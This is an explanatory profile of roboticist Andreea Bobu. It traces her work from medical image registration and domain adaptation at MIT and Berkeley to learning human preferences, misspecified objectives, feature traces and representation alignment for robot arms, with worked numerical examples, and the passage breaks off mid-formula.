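# Andreea Bobu: career and research from Berkeley's InterACT Lab to MIT

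## Education at MIT and the move into robotics, 2013–2018

Andreea Bobu is a roboticist and assistant professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in the Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics and the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). The MIT AeroAstro page *Andreea Bobu* lists her title as Boeing Career Development Professor. She leads the CLEAR Lab and studies how robots can learn what people want from limited, often faulty human input.

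Bobu grew up in Romania and decided in second grade that she wanted to study computer science. Woods, in *Human Centric Robot Learning with MIT CSAIL Assistant Professor Andreea Bobu*, traces this decision to a government-sponsored Informatics Club, where Bobu wrote a loop that added thousands of numbers almost instantly. Seeing how much faster this was than adding by hand gave her the idea that computers could make people's lives easier.

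Bobu studied at MIT from 2013 to 2017, earning a bachelor's degree in computer science and engineering with a minor in mathematics. Her curriculum vitae lists three undergraduate advisors, Adrian Dalca, Polina Golland and Stefanie Jegelka. It also shows that she taught throughout her degree. She assisted in a first-year laboratory course, tutored algorithms, lectured on Java for a month, and taught probability and group theory to middle-school pupils. She was drawn to courses in artificial intelligence, probability and inference. She told Woods that her only exposure to robotics was one introductory course, taught by Nick Roy and Sertac Karaman.

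### Aligning brain scans with most of the brain missing

As an undergraduate, she did research in medical imaging. By early 2015 she was working with Dalca and Golland on image registration, according to NAMIC Wiki's *2015 Winter Project Week*. Registering two brain scans means matching each point in one to the point in the other that shows the same anatomy, then warping the first scan until the two line up. Medical researchers need this step before they can compare patients. Once every scan is aligned to a common reference brain, called an atlas, they can outline a structure once on the atlas and transfer that outline to each patient's scan.

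Registration works well on research scans, which are dense and slow to make, but hospital scanners save time by recording widely spaced slices. In *Patch-Based Discrete Registration of Clinical Brain Images*, a 2016 workshop paper, Dalca, Bobu and colleagues worked with a study that had collected thousands of such scans from stroke patients, each within 48 hours of the stroke. Measurements within a slice are 0.85 mm apart, but the slices are 5 to 7 mm apart, and software has to fill in the tissue between them by interpolation. Most registration programs follow gradients, the rate at which brightness changes from point to point, and rely on anatomy varying smoothly. They can fail completely when anatomy changes abruptly between slices, as it may over a gap of several millimetres.

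The 2016 method avoids gradients. It lays a grid of control points over the patient's scan and gives each point a finite list of moves, up to two voxels in each dimension (a voxel is the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel). That makes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible displacements per point. The program then looks for the set of displacements D with the lowest total energy:

E(D) = Σ Φₓ(dₓ) + λ Σ ‖dₓ − dₓ′‖²

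The first sum measures how badly the two images match at each point x after its displacement dₓ. The second adds a penalty when neighbouring points move differently, so that the brain bends without tearing. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

Other researchers had already built discrete registration of this kind. What Dalca and colleagues changed was the matching term Φ. The usual version compares one voxel with one other voxel, and in a sparse scan most voxels are interpolated guesses. Theirs compares small blocks of voxels, or patches, and weights every comparison by how far the scanner had really observed the values:

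Φₓ(d) = Σ W(z) · (M(x+z) − F(x+d+z))² / Σ W(z)

Here M is the patient's scan, F is the atlas, and z runs over the positions in the patch. The weight W(z) is close to 1 where both images contain measured data and close to 0 where software filled in missing data. The team made each patch large enough to contain at least two real slices, so that every comparison used some measured data.

They tested the method on 100 randomly selected scans from the stroke study, after tuning its settings on 18 others. For each patient, they transferred an outline of the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled cavities, from the atlas to the scan and measured its overlap with a hand-drawn outline. They compared the results with those of ANTs, the registration program that had performed best on these scans in their earlier work. The patch method scored higher on every patient when ANTs ran with its default settings.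 In a fairer comparison, with a version of ANTs that the team had tuned for stroke scans, the patch method scored higher on 92% of patients, by 4.1 points on average on a 100-point overlap scale. In 31% of patients the gain exceeded five points, often because ANTs had made large errors.

The test was narrow, covering only one structure in one group of patients, but the choice was sensible because the study aimed to measure white-matter disease beside the ventricles. The method was also slow, taking about two hours for a pair of images. The paper won the best paper award at the Patch-MI workshop.

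### Computer vision at Berkeley

Bobu began her doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2017, working first in computer vision. She wrote *Adapting to Continuously Shifting Domains* (2018) with Eric Tzeng, Judy Hoffman and Trevor Darrell, and it appeared in the workshop track of the International Conference on Learning Representations. The paper addressed what happens when the data a system encounters drift steadily away from its training data, a problem Hoffman and Darrell had already studied with Saenko in *Continuous Manifold Based Adaptation for Evolving Visual Domains* (2014).

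Its motivating example is a self-driving car whose vision system has learned to recognise things in sunshine and gets worse at it in rain. Engineers call this change in conditions a domain shift. They could correct for it by labelling thousands of rainy images, but labels cost money. The standard alternative, unsupervised domain adaptation, uses unlabelled rainy images. It adjusts the network until rainy and sunny images produce similar internal patterns, then reuses the old classifier. This works well only when the two conditions are similar.

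Rain, however, usually develops gradually, so the Berkeley team adapted the network in stages, each starting from the network produced by the last. No stage had to handle the full change at once. Working in stages created another problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in which a network adjusting to new conditions overwrites what it needed for the old ones. To counter this, the team used replay: they stored a sample of images from every stage, along with the scores the network had given them at the time, and penalised later versions for scoring them differently. Because the stored scores are the network's own predictions, an error at one stage can carry over into the next.

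The main test used handwritten digits. The network had labels for upright digits only and had to adapt to unlabelled digits at seven further angles, in steps of 45°. Without adaptation, it averaged 43.0% correct over all eight angles. Two established methods that adapted to all the angles at once reached 43.5% and 47.2%. Adapting in stages without replay did no better overall, at 45.7%, because the network scored 96.0% on the last angle it had seen but only 15.1% on the first one it had adapted to. *Adapting to Continuously Shifting Domains* reports an average of 90.4% with replay. This is probably an error, since the paper's figures for the eight angles average only 87.2%, but the lead over the best rival is still about 40 points. A network with labels at every angle got 97.0%. Keeping just 1% of the old images for replay lowered accuracy by fewer than ten points.

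A second experiment used the video game Pong with the colours partly inverted. An agent that had mastered the normal game, winning 21 to 0, lost by a small margin on average when the colours were 30% inverted. The staged method restored its perfect score, although the agent received no reward signal while it adapted.

One experiment rotated digits and the other tinted a game; neither involved weather or a camera on a road. The experimenters knew the order of these artificial shifts in advance, and the paper is best read as showing that staging and replay depend on each other. *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Gradually Varying Domains* (2022), by other researchers, also used replay and rotating digits, but its method no longer needed the original training data.

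### From images to people

Bobu moved from computer vision to human-robot interaction under Anca Dragan, who became her doctoral advisor. Woods writes that Bobu wanted problems closer to her interest in technology for people. Her first robotics paper appeared in 2018, the same year as the work on shifting domains.

Bobu explained the move by comparing robotics with her work on brain scans, which came before her work in computer vision. In robotics, she told Woods, "we have sparse data from people", because human input is hard to get and a robot has few chances to ask for it. In both fields she saw the task as getting a lot of information out of very little data to build something that helps people. The parallel holds only up to a point, because the team working on the stroke scans knew exactly which voxels the scanner had measured and which were filler, and could set the weights accordingly,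 while a robot has no such record of which parts of a person's nudge to its arm are informative.

Dragan had joined the Berkeley faculty in 2015, after a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon on robot motion that makes the robot's goal easy for people to infer. She led the InterACT Lab (Interactive Autonomy and Collaborative Technologies). In an interview with Craig, Chari and colleagues (2017) in *Dynamical Systems*, she described the lab's seven-jointed JACO robot arm, used for physical tasks, and its driving simulator, which had a steering wheel, pedals and a monitor.

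Dragan (2017) set out the lab's programme at the time in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*. She argued that robots already planned with models of physics but, to work around people, would also need models of how people think and choose. For example, a self-driving car that treats other drivers as moving obstacles may never merge, while one that accounts for their reactions can move in because the driver behind is able to slow down. In one of the lab's simulations, a car tested whether other drivers were paying attention by edging into an intersection, since an attentive driver brakes and a distracted one carries on.

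Other work in the lab examined what people infer from a robot's movements. The lab's work on robots' goals mattered most for Bobu, and explaining it requires four terms that recur throughout her research.

### A cup of coffee and a laptop

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup of coffee across a desk with a laptop on it. The robot could go straight over the keyboard or around the laptop, and it needs some way of scoring the two routes to choose between them. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, Bobu's dissertation (2023), uses a similar example.

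A **feature** is one measurable aspect of the task that may matter to a person, such as the length of the path, the tilt of the cup, or the cup's distance from the laptop. The **representation** is the set of features that a person or robot takes into account. A **reward function** turns these features into a score for how good a state or behaviour is, and the robot plans its actions to get a high score. In the simplest case, the function multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.

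In an invented example, the straight path is 1.0 m long, the detour is 1.3 m, and the robot loses one point per metre. A second feature measures closeness to the laptop, with a value of 0.4 for the straight path and 0 for the detour. If closeness has a weight of zero, the straight path scores −1.0 and the detour −1.3, so the robot carries the coffee over the keyboard. If the weight is −2, the straight path drops to −1.8 and the robot takes the detour. The arm and the planner are the same in both cases, and only the weight on closeness differs.

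Somebody has to supply that weight, and Dragan complained that engineers simply wrote it down. "We, people, are terrible at specifying what we want", she wrote, citing King Midas. In her interview with Craig and colleagues, she blamed corner cases and new situations that designers fail to think of, and warned that a system that gets better at pursuing its given objective may produce worse surprises. An abstract for one of her talks, published by the Canadian computer-vision society CIPPRS, adds that robots are usually used by someone other than their designers. Ultimately, the robot should do what that end-user wants, though the designer may never meet them.

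Dragan therefore wanted robots to treat the reward function as hidden in the person's head, and the person's behaviour as evidence about it. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called **inverse reinforcement learning**. It reverses ordinary planning, which starts from a reward function and finds good behaviour.

Suppose the robot considers the two laptop weights above, zero and two, equally likely, and then watches its owner carry the cup around the laptop. In Dragan's model, people choose approximately well, with the probability of a path proportional to the exponential of its score. An owner who doesn't care about the laptop would then still take the detour about 43% of the time, and one who does care would take it about 62% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the robot's belief that the owner cares rises from 50% to 59%, and a second detour raises it to 68%. Each observation shifts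 the odds only a little, so data from people are valuable, and a robot that can learn from more kinds of behaviour has an advantage. Dragan listed several kinds that her lab was exploring besides full demonstrations, including comparisons, orders and physical corrections, in which a person pushes or pulls the moving arm to show how its path should change.

All of this arithmetic requires the robot's representation to include the laptop. Bobu notes in her dissertation that almost any designer will think of efficient motion and a level cup, but people's other preferences vary with the person, the room and the task, and even "close" means different things to different owners. A robot that represents only path length and tilt has no weight for distance from the laptop to adjust when its owner steers the cup away from the keyboard. It will still interpret the movement using the features it has,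 and may infer that its owner likes long routes. Bobu's first robotics paper, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), aimed to let a robot detect when this was happening.

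## Research with Dragan, Bajcsy and Fisac on misread human input, 2018–2020

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) introduced the problem with the example of a robot arm carrying a cup. The robot's owner pushes the arm down because she wants cups to stay close to the table. The robot has no feature for distance from the table, but it will still interpret the push using the features it has.

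The journal paper extended Bobu's 2018 conference paper, in which Bobu and colleagues gave a different example. A woman pushes the robot's arm away from her body, but the robot measures its distance from the table and not from people. It therefore detects only the change in height and learns to carry the cup lower.

Both robots have a **misspecified hypothesis space**, a set of candidate objectives that does not contain what the person wants. Keeping track of uncertainty does not solve this, because Bayes' rule only divides probability among the candidates. The candidate that best fits the push gains probability even when all of them fit it badly. Bobu and her co-authors wanted the robot to detect when none of them fit.

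### From pedestrians to pushes

The idea came from work on drones by Andrea Bajcsy and Jaime Fisac, two doctoral students at Berkeley. Fisac's research there centred on collision avoidance and multi-agent systems, according to *Jaime Fernandez Fisac*, a profile from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. He and Bajcsy were equal first authors, working with other colleagues, of *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018), which studied a small quadcopter crossing a room where a person is walking. The drone predicted the person's path by assuming that she was heading fairly directly for a known goal.

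A number called β controls how directly the model expects a person to move toward their goal. At β = 0 the model predicts random steps, and as β grows it predicts the shortest path with more certainty. Researchers usually call β the rationality coefficient, but Fisac and colleagues treated it more practically, as a measure of how well the robot's model explains what the person is doing. If someone swerves around a coffee spill that is missing from a drone's model, her path looks irrational because the model is incomplete. When the drone lowers its estimate of β, its predictions spread over more of the room and it gives her more space.

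The team recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. They compared the drone that estimated β with two others, one with fixed high confidence and one with fixed low confidence. All three did about equally well when people walked straight to a known goal. When people had to avoid an unmodelled spill, the drone that estimated β kept a safe distance almost every time and arrived sooner than the other two. When people walked to a goal missing from the drone's list, it came no closer to them than the others did and finished several seconds faster. Because the walks were recorded, the simulations could not show how people would react to the drone. Researchers are still developing this approach. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) cites the quadcopter study and uses hardware to speed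 up the inference.

Bobu and her coauthors applied the same idea, previously used to predict where people will go, to learning how people want a robot to behave. Bajcsy had already worked on this second problem, publishing a method in 2017 with Losey, O'Malley and Dragan for learning objectives from physical corrections. Bobu's team built on that method and compared their own against it. Bobu was first author of the 2018 paper, with Bajcsy, Fisac and Dragan. Sampada Deglurkar, a student Bobu mentored, joined them for the journal version, which added learning from full demonstrations. In her dissertation's acknowledgments, Bobu thanked Bajcsy "for mentoring me" and Fisac for enthusiasm that kept her motivated.

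### Treating confidence as an unknown

These papers score behaviour by cost, which is reward with the sign reversed. Their model of human choice is the exponential one that Dragan used, known as the **Boltzmann model**, with β added to it. If a person's objective gives the features weights θ, the probability that they provide a particular input u, such as a push, is

P(u | θ, β) = exp(−β C(u; θ)) / Σ exp(−β C(u′; θ))

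Here C(u; θ) is the cost of that input and of the motion it produces, and the sum runs over all the inputs u′ the person could have given instead. For continuous inputs, the sum becomes an integral.

Most earlier methods fixed β in advance. Bobu and colleagues made it a second unknown and called it **situational confidence**, the robot's estimate of how well any of its candidate objectives explains what the person did. The robot holds a joint belief b(θ, β), a probability for every combination of objective and confidence, and revises it after each input:

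b′(θ, β) ∝ P(u | θ, β) · b(θ, β)

In an invented example, a person has three options, which cost 1, 2 and 3 under every hypothesis the robot has. The robot considers β = 0 and β = 1 equally likely. If β is 0, the person chooses at random, so each option has a probability of 0.33. If β is 1, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the person picks the option that costs 3, which is much more likely under β = 0, the probability of β = 1 drops from 0.5 to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.33), or about 0.21. Picking the same option again would lower it to about 0.07. If the person had picked the option that costs 1 instead, the probability would have risen to about 0.67.

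The costs in this example are the same under every hypothesis, so the robot learns nothing about which objective is right. In a second example, the robot has two equally likely hypotheses. The options cost 1, 2 and 3 under A, and 3, 2 and 1 under B. The person picks the option that is cheapest under A. The robot would raise its probability for A from 50% to 88% if it assumed β = 1, but only to 70% if it treated β as unknown, because it would then allow for the chance that the choice had nothing to do with either hypothesis. If β = 0, all objectives predict the input equally well, so the robot's belief about θ does not change.

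Doubling every weight in θ while halving β leaves the predictions unchanged, so β can be interpreted only once the scale of the weights is fixed. The team fixed it by giving every candidate θ a length of one.

If β is low for every objective, a robot sharing a task with someone can stop and ask what they meant, while a robot receiving occasional corrections can ignore the push and carry on. Neither robot learns what the person wanted, and in her later doctoral work Bobu turned to teaching robots the missing feature.

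### Making the update fast enough

The exact calculation requires a sum over every possible path and every possible objective. For demonstrations, the robot can do the calculation afterwards, so the team used a coarse grid of 19 sets of weights and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. They approximated the space of all paths with 1,500 samples. They had no theoretical justification for how they sampled the paths, but observed that it worked.

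A person pushing a moving arm expects it to respond immediately, and even this grid would be too slow. For corrections, the team therefore estimated β separately from θ, using the effort behind the push. They assumed that people decide how they want the features to change and then push no harder than they need to. After a push u, the robot works out u\*, the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and computes

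β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

The number k is the dimension of the push, which is 7 for torques on a seven-jointed arm, and λ sets how much effort matters. Pushing straight down is an efficient way to lower a cup, so u and u\* are close and β̂ is high. Pushing mostly sideways lowers the cup only as a side effect, which suggests the person wanted something else. If λ = 1 and the push has a squared size of 10, in invented units, β̂ is 3.5 when the smallest sufficient push has a squared size of 9, and about 0.44 when it has a squared size of 2.

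Next, the robot converts β̂ into a probability that its features can explain the push. The team calibrated this step with recorded pushes from people whom they had told what to correct, so they knew in each case whether the robot had the relevant feature. Finally, the robot changes its weights:

θ′ = θ − α · w · (change in features)

The step size is α. The robot uses β̂ and the change in features to compute w, the probability that one of its objectives explains the push. The 2017 method amounts to always setting w = 1. When w is close to 0, the weights barely change.

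The team aimed for 60 updates a second, but the path planner was too slow, and the robot ignored further pushes until it had finished replanning.

### Tests on a seven-jointed arm

In demonstrations, twelve people guided the lab's JACO arm to move a cup from a cupboard shelf, across a laptop, to the table. The robot's model had three features: efficient motion, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right objective. When they asked people to keep it away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, its confidence was low for every objective, as it should have been.

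Two further cases went less well. The team moved the person to a different starting position and again asked for demonstrations that kept the cup away from the body. Some of the paths also happened to stay clear of the laptop, so the robot wrongly inferred, with high confidence, that the laptop was what mattered.

The other difficulty involved a feature the robot did have, but whose definition didn't match what people meant by it. The table feature added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the ideal demonstration moved the cup straight down to the table and kept it there. People lowered the cup gradually instead. The robot could not clearly identify the objective from one such demonstration, but it could from all twelve together.

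For corrections, the team recruited twelve more people and recorded one push from each during a run. They then varied which features the robot's model included when it analysed the pushes. Estimates of β were significantly higher when the model included the feature the person was correcting. Pushes aimed at a missing feature still noticeably changed the included ones, so a robot that learned from every push would have picked up false preferences.

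The main user study tested the method live with 12 participants aged 18 to 30. Ten had a technical background, and none had used this robot before. The arm carried a cup either too high above the table or at the wrong angle, and the robot either had or lacked the relevant feature, which made four tasks. Each participant did all four with both the new method and the older one that treated every push as reliable, without knowing how either worked. The experimenters showed participants the path they should teach so that everyone had the same goal. When the robot lacked the feature, participants also had to correct any unwanted changes that their pushes caused.

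The team measured regret, defined as the gap in feature values between the robot's actual path and the ideal one. They also measured how far the weights moved during learning. Both measures were significantly lower with the new method when the robot lacked the relevant feature, but did not differ significantly between the two methods when it had the feature.

In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the new method, including less need to undo their own corrections. They rated the two methods similarly for completing the task and for understanding how they wanted it done. This would be expected of a method that stops the robot from learning the wrong thing but does not teach it the right one. Twelve people are too few to establish that the new method performs as well as the other when the robot's features are adequate, although the regret results showed no sign that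 it performed worse. The robot also depended on calibration data from very similar pushes on the same arm, and the team could not yet automate that step.

Bobu and her co-authors thought the biggest limitation was that a more expressive hypothesis space is more likely to contain some objective that accounts for an input the robot has misunderstood. The robot then treats the mismatch as slight noise. They thought better engineering would not remove this problem, which occurred in the laptop case with only three features. Although a richer model is less likely to be missing something, any omission is harder to detect. The only remedy the team could offer was more data, varied enough that no single wrong objective could explain all of it.

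### Counting similar paths once

The team also noted that low confidence may mean either that the robot lacks a feature or that the Boltzmann model describes people's choices poorly, and that the method cannot distinguish the two. Bobu, Dexter Scobee, Fisac, Shankar Sastry and Dragan then questioned the Boltzmann model itself in *LESS is More* (2020), with Bobu and Scobee as equal first authors.

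Suppose a person can walk around an obstacle on the left or on the right, and both paths are equally good. The Boltzmann model gives "left" a probability of 50%. Now add two more paths on the right, nearly identical to the first. The model treats all four as separate options, so the probability of "left" falls to 25%, although the person's situation hasn't really changed. Economists have known about this problem with duplicate options since at least 1960. It matters more for robots, because an arm can move along a continuum of paths, most of which have many near-copies.

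The alternative, LESS (Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections), divides each path's usual Boltzmann weight by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

P(path) ∝ exp(reward of path) / Σ similarity(path, other path)

The sum includes the path itself, with a similarity of 1, and similarity falls towards 0 as two paths' features diverge. If the three right-hand paths count as identical, each has a sum of 3 and therefore a weight of 1/3. The left-hand path has a weight of 1, so "left" is back at 50%. If the right-hand paths were only partly similar, with a similarity of 0.8 to one another, "left" would come out at about 46%.

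Bobu and colleagues tested the prediction online with 80 people, three of whom they excluded for failing an attention check. One group chose between a left and a right path on a grid, and 47.5% went left. Another group of 37 saw the same grid with two extra paths on the right. Based on the first group's preferences, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. In the experiment, 41% went left, which differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS one.

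This is good evidence against counting every path separately, at least in a simple choice on a screen. The evidence for LESS is weaker, since 41% of 37 is only 15 people. The LESS prediction also treated the three right-hand paths as exact duplicates, but participants preferred one of them to the other two, which neither model predicted.

The choice of model also affects what a robot learns from a demonstration. Under the Boltzmann model, a path with many near-copies gets a low probability even if the person chose it carefully, so the robot learns too little from it. The robot learns too much from a path with few similar alternatives. In simulation, the team drew 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model and had the robot interpret them with both. Inference was more accurate when the robot assumed the model that had generated the data, whether that was Boltzmann or LESS. The simulations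 therefore show that the choice matters, but whether LESS is the better choice depends on how people behave.

The last experiment used real demonstrations from 12 people on the JACO arm. The team could not know the participants' true objectives, so they checked whether the robot's inferences stayed consistent when they changed the random sample of alternative paths it compared each demonstration with. On the laptop-avoidance task, LESS was more consistent than the Boltzmann model with samples of up to 100 paths, and the difference disappeared at 300. When the robot learned from all 12 people at once, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. The team suspected that the few demonstrations in sparse regions were dominating the Boltzmann inference, which would make its results consistent but not necessarily accurate. However, they could not rule out that the Boltzmann model is preferable when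 demonstrations are plentiful and varied.

*LESS is More* won the best paper award at the 2020 ACM/IEEE International Conference on Human-Robot Interaction. The journal paper on situational confidence received an honourable mention for the *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* best paper award, which Bobu lists under 2021 in her CV.

Bajcsy is now an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where she directs the CMU Intent Lab. Fisac worked at the self-driving car company Waymo before joining Princeton in August 2020. He is an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering there and heads the Safe Robotics Lab. Dragan announced in her talk *Optimized Misalignment* that she was taking leave from Berkeley to join Google DeepMind. Her profile at the research organisation FAR.AI lists her as DeepMind's director of AI safety and alignment and as an associate professor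 at Berkeley.

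## Feature teaching, the NVIDIA internship and the dissertation, 2020–2023

Bobu worked with Marius Wiggert, Claire Tomlin and Dragan at Berkeley on ways for a person to supply a feature that a robot lacked. Their first paper on the subject was *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (FERL; Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020).

Other researchers had already avoided hand-written features with deep inverse reinforcement learning, in which a neural network takes in the raw state, such as the positions of the robot's joints and nearby objects, and learns the whole reward function from demonstrations. But many reward functions fit the same demonstrations. Someone who carries a cup around a laptop may want to protect the laptop, or may just like curved paths. The robot has to learn from the demonstrations which features matter and, at the same time, how much each one counts. With FERL, the robot learns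 the feature first and then how much it counts.

### How a feature trace works

A **feature trace** is a sequence of states along which the value of one feature steadily falls. To teach a robot the feature "closeness to a laptop", a person holds the robot's hand directly above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. They repeat this from other heights and in other directions. They never have to put a number on closeness, a task people are unreliable at.

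The training data come from the order of the states. Each state in a trace should have a higher feature value than every state after it, so a trace of 10 states gives 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 ordered pairs. The feature is a small neural network φ that assigns a value to any state s, and the probability that one state ranks above another is

P(s above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

Suppose the network gives 0.9 to an early state and 0.2 to a later one. The formula gives the correct order a probability of 67%. Training adjusts the network to raise this probability across all the pairs. Because the order is only probable, the network can still learn when the person's hand is unsteady.

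These pairs do not show whether two traces began at the same level. By default, the method assumes that every trace runs from the feature's highest value to its lowest, so it pairs starts with starts and ends with ends. It trains the network to give each of these pairs a probability of 50%. Ten traces of 10 states produce 450 ordered pairs and 90 matched ones, or 540 training examples. If a trace cannot cover the whole range, the person can rate its start and end.

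The robot then adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero and uses the push it could not explain to update its weights, as it would for any other correction. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if the push lowers total closeness to the laptop from 6 to 2 and the step size is 0.5, the new weight rises from 0 to 2. The robot then replans with a penalty for passing near the laptop. In practice, the team updated only the feature that the push had changed most, because earlier work had found that people can more easily correct one feature at a time.

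### Experts and novices as teachers

First, people who knew the method taught six features to the lab's JACO arm. Bobu and colleagues checked each learned feature on 10,000 states from across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough to teach distance from the table and closeness to the laptop. The network learned only the general shape of the hardest feature, which penalised moving over either of two objects and, to a lesser extent, passing between them.

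The network also performed poorly when it received both positions and orientations, because it picked up chance correlations between them, so the team trained each feature on one or the other. The method still required some hand-engineering, since a designer had to decide which raw measurements were relevant.

In the comparison with deep inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the robot started with two features and lacked a third. The deep IRL network also received those two features, along with demonstrations that the team had chosen to be informative and that contained more states than FERL's traces. FERL's reward function was closer to the true one at every amount of data tested. It improved steadily with more traces, while the deep IRL network showed no such trend with more demonstrations. The tests suited FERL because the true reward was a weighted sum of features, the form FERL uses.

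Because the pandemic kept novices away from the real arm, twelve of them used a cursor to drag a simulated one, giving ten traces for each of three features. Eleven were men, and all had technical backgrounds. The features they taught were much closer in quality to the experts' than to untrained networks. When the team combined these features with expert corrections, FERL beat the rival method, even though the rival had expert demonstrations from the physical robot. However, the team had told the participants which features to teach. Someone correcting a robot at home would first have to work out what was bothering them, and might not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort.

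*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) reports a harder test, in which the robot began with no features. People taught it one, two or three features and then gave a few demonstrations to show how to combine them. When experts taught the features, FERL did better than end-to-end learning on the tasks with two or three features, but it had no reliable advantage with features taught by novices.

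Bobu and colleagues advised caution about this negative result, since the competing method again had expert data from the real arm. That cannot be the whole explanation, because FERL had outperformed it under the same disadvantage when only one feature was missing. A reward function built entirely from novice-taught features contains the errors of all of them. On this evidence, traces are a good way to fill gaps in a nearly complete representation, but it has not been shown that ordinary users could build one from nothing.

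### Point clouds at NVIDIA

FERL also required the location of every object. A robot with a depth camera has only a point cloud, a set of thousands of points on the surfaces around it, and learning a feature directly from such data would take far more human input. Bobu worked on this problem as an intern in NVIDIA's robotics group in summer 2021. Bobu, Paxton and colleagues published the resulting paper, *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (2021), in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* in 2022.

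The paper's "concepts" are features that describe objects and their relations, such as "above", "near" and "aligned". In a simulator, the software knows each object's exact position and bounding box, the smallest box that encloses it. The method uses this extra information in two stages:

1. A person answers questions about simulated scenes, and a small network learns the concept from the objects' simple geometry.
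2. That network labels a much larger set of simulated scenes, and a second network learns to recognise the concept from their point clouds.

After training, the robot needs only its camera and the second network. The person works on the easy version of the problem, and the simulator supplies enough data for the hard version. But any mistake in the first network can spread to the labels that train the second.

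Bobu and colleagues tested the new method on nine spatial concepts. After 500 questions, it classified at least 80% of the test data correctly in most cases, while a network trained directly on point clouds with randomly chosen questions did little better than chance. That network did better on the simple concepts when it was given the more informative questions chosen for the new method, but it still failed on six concepts that involved affordances, the ways an object can be used.

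These comparisons show that the method needs fewer labels, but a simulated human answered the questions, so they don't show how well the method would work when real people make mistakes. 500 questions is also a lot to ask of one user. Bobu and colleagues used the learned concepts to plan motions on a real Franka arm with seven joints as well.

Bobu lists a related invention in her CV, "Concept Training Technique for Machine Learning", with the same seven people as inventors. She identifies it as "U.S. Patent 17982401", but this has the form of an application number (series 17, serial number 982,401), so the entry is evidence of an application, not of a granted patent.

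### Learning all the features at once

Some features are hard to teach separately because people cannot easily break down what they care about. For emotion, Bobu and her colleagues borrowed three scales from psychology, which are valence (pleasantness), arousal (intensity) and dominance (sense of control). People labelled a robot's movements, and the robot learned where each movement belonged on the three scales. In her dissertation, Bobu describes the resulting motions as ranging from happy skipping to fearful tiptoeing.

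Most preferences have no such ready-made structure. In *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), short for Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning, a person watches three robot movements and picks the two that are most alike. Two paths may look different but still seem alike to someone who notices that both keep the cup low and away from the laptop. The answers therefore give information about the person's features without the person having to name them.

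A neural network turns each movement into a short list of numbers, called an embedding. Training should place the two similar movements, A and B, close together and the third, C, farther away. If d is the squared distance between two embeddings, the penalty for one answer is

max(d(A,B) − d(A,C) + m, 0) + max(d(B,A) − d(B,C) + m, 0)

The margin m sets how much farther C has to be from A and B than they are from each other. In a made-up example, m = 1 and A and B are 1 apart. If C is 4 from each of them, the penalty is zero. If C is 1.5 from each, the penalty is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and training moves the embeddings. After training, the robot can learn one person's reward function on top of the embedding by asking which of two movements that person prefers.

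The team first used simulated people who cared about four known features. Each movement of the simulated JACO arm consisted of 2,037 numbers. With 1,000 similarity answers, SIRL recovered the features better than any rival method and predicted preferences more accurately. With only 100 answers, it did no better than chance at predicting preferences on the arm. An untrained random network often did better than networks trained on preference questions, apparently because the trained networks had learned misleading patterns, and correcting these was harder than starting without any.

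Ten people, most of them with technical backgrounds, then answered 100 similarity questions and 100 preference questions each. To keep the task manageable, the team reduced the features to two, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. The embedding trained on everyone's similarity answers predicted these features about twice as well as a random network. It also predicted preferences significantly better, and worked almost as well for a person whose similarity answers the team had left out of training. People could therefore share the work of building a representation and still teach the robot their own preferences.

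The improvement was much smaller than in simulation. Some participants judged the same movements differently from different camera angles, and some did not know how to answer when two movements matched on one feature but differed on the other. The experimenters had also described both features beforehand, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledged that they had almost "engineered" the participants' representation. It is therefore unclear whether similarity questions can uncover features that nobody has mentioned.

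### The dissertation and the alignment formula

Bobu brought this work together in her 2023 dissertation, in which she argued that robots should treat people as active participants rather than static sources of data. A dataset of past behaviour cannot cover every person, room and task a robot will encounter, but the person in the room knows what matters to them and can teach the robot. Dragan chaired the committee. The other members were Tomlin, Ken Goldberg and Maya Cakmak, a University of Washington roboticist who had co-written the NVIDIA paper.

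The dissertation sets four requirements for a robot's representation:

- It should capture everything the person cares about in the task.
- It should leave out whatever is irrelevant.
- The robot should be able to recover the person's representation from it with little human effort.
- People should be able to understand it.

These come from a chapter based on a paper with Andi Peng, Pulkit Agrawal and Julie Shah of MIT, and Dragan. That paper appeared as *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024). It expresses **representation alignment**, the degree to which a person's representation can be recovered simply from the robot's, as a score:

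ψ(φR, φH) = −min_F Σ ‖FᵀφR(oR) − φH(oH)‖² − λ · dim(ΦR)

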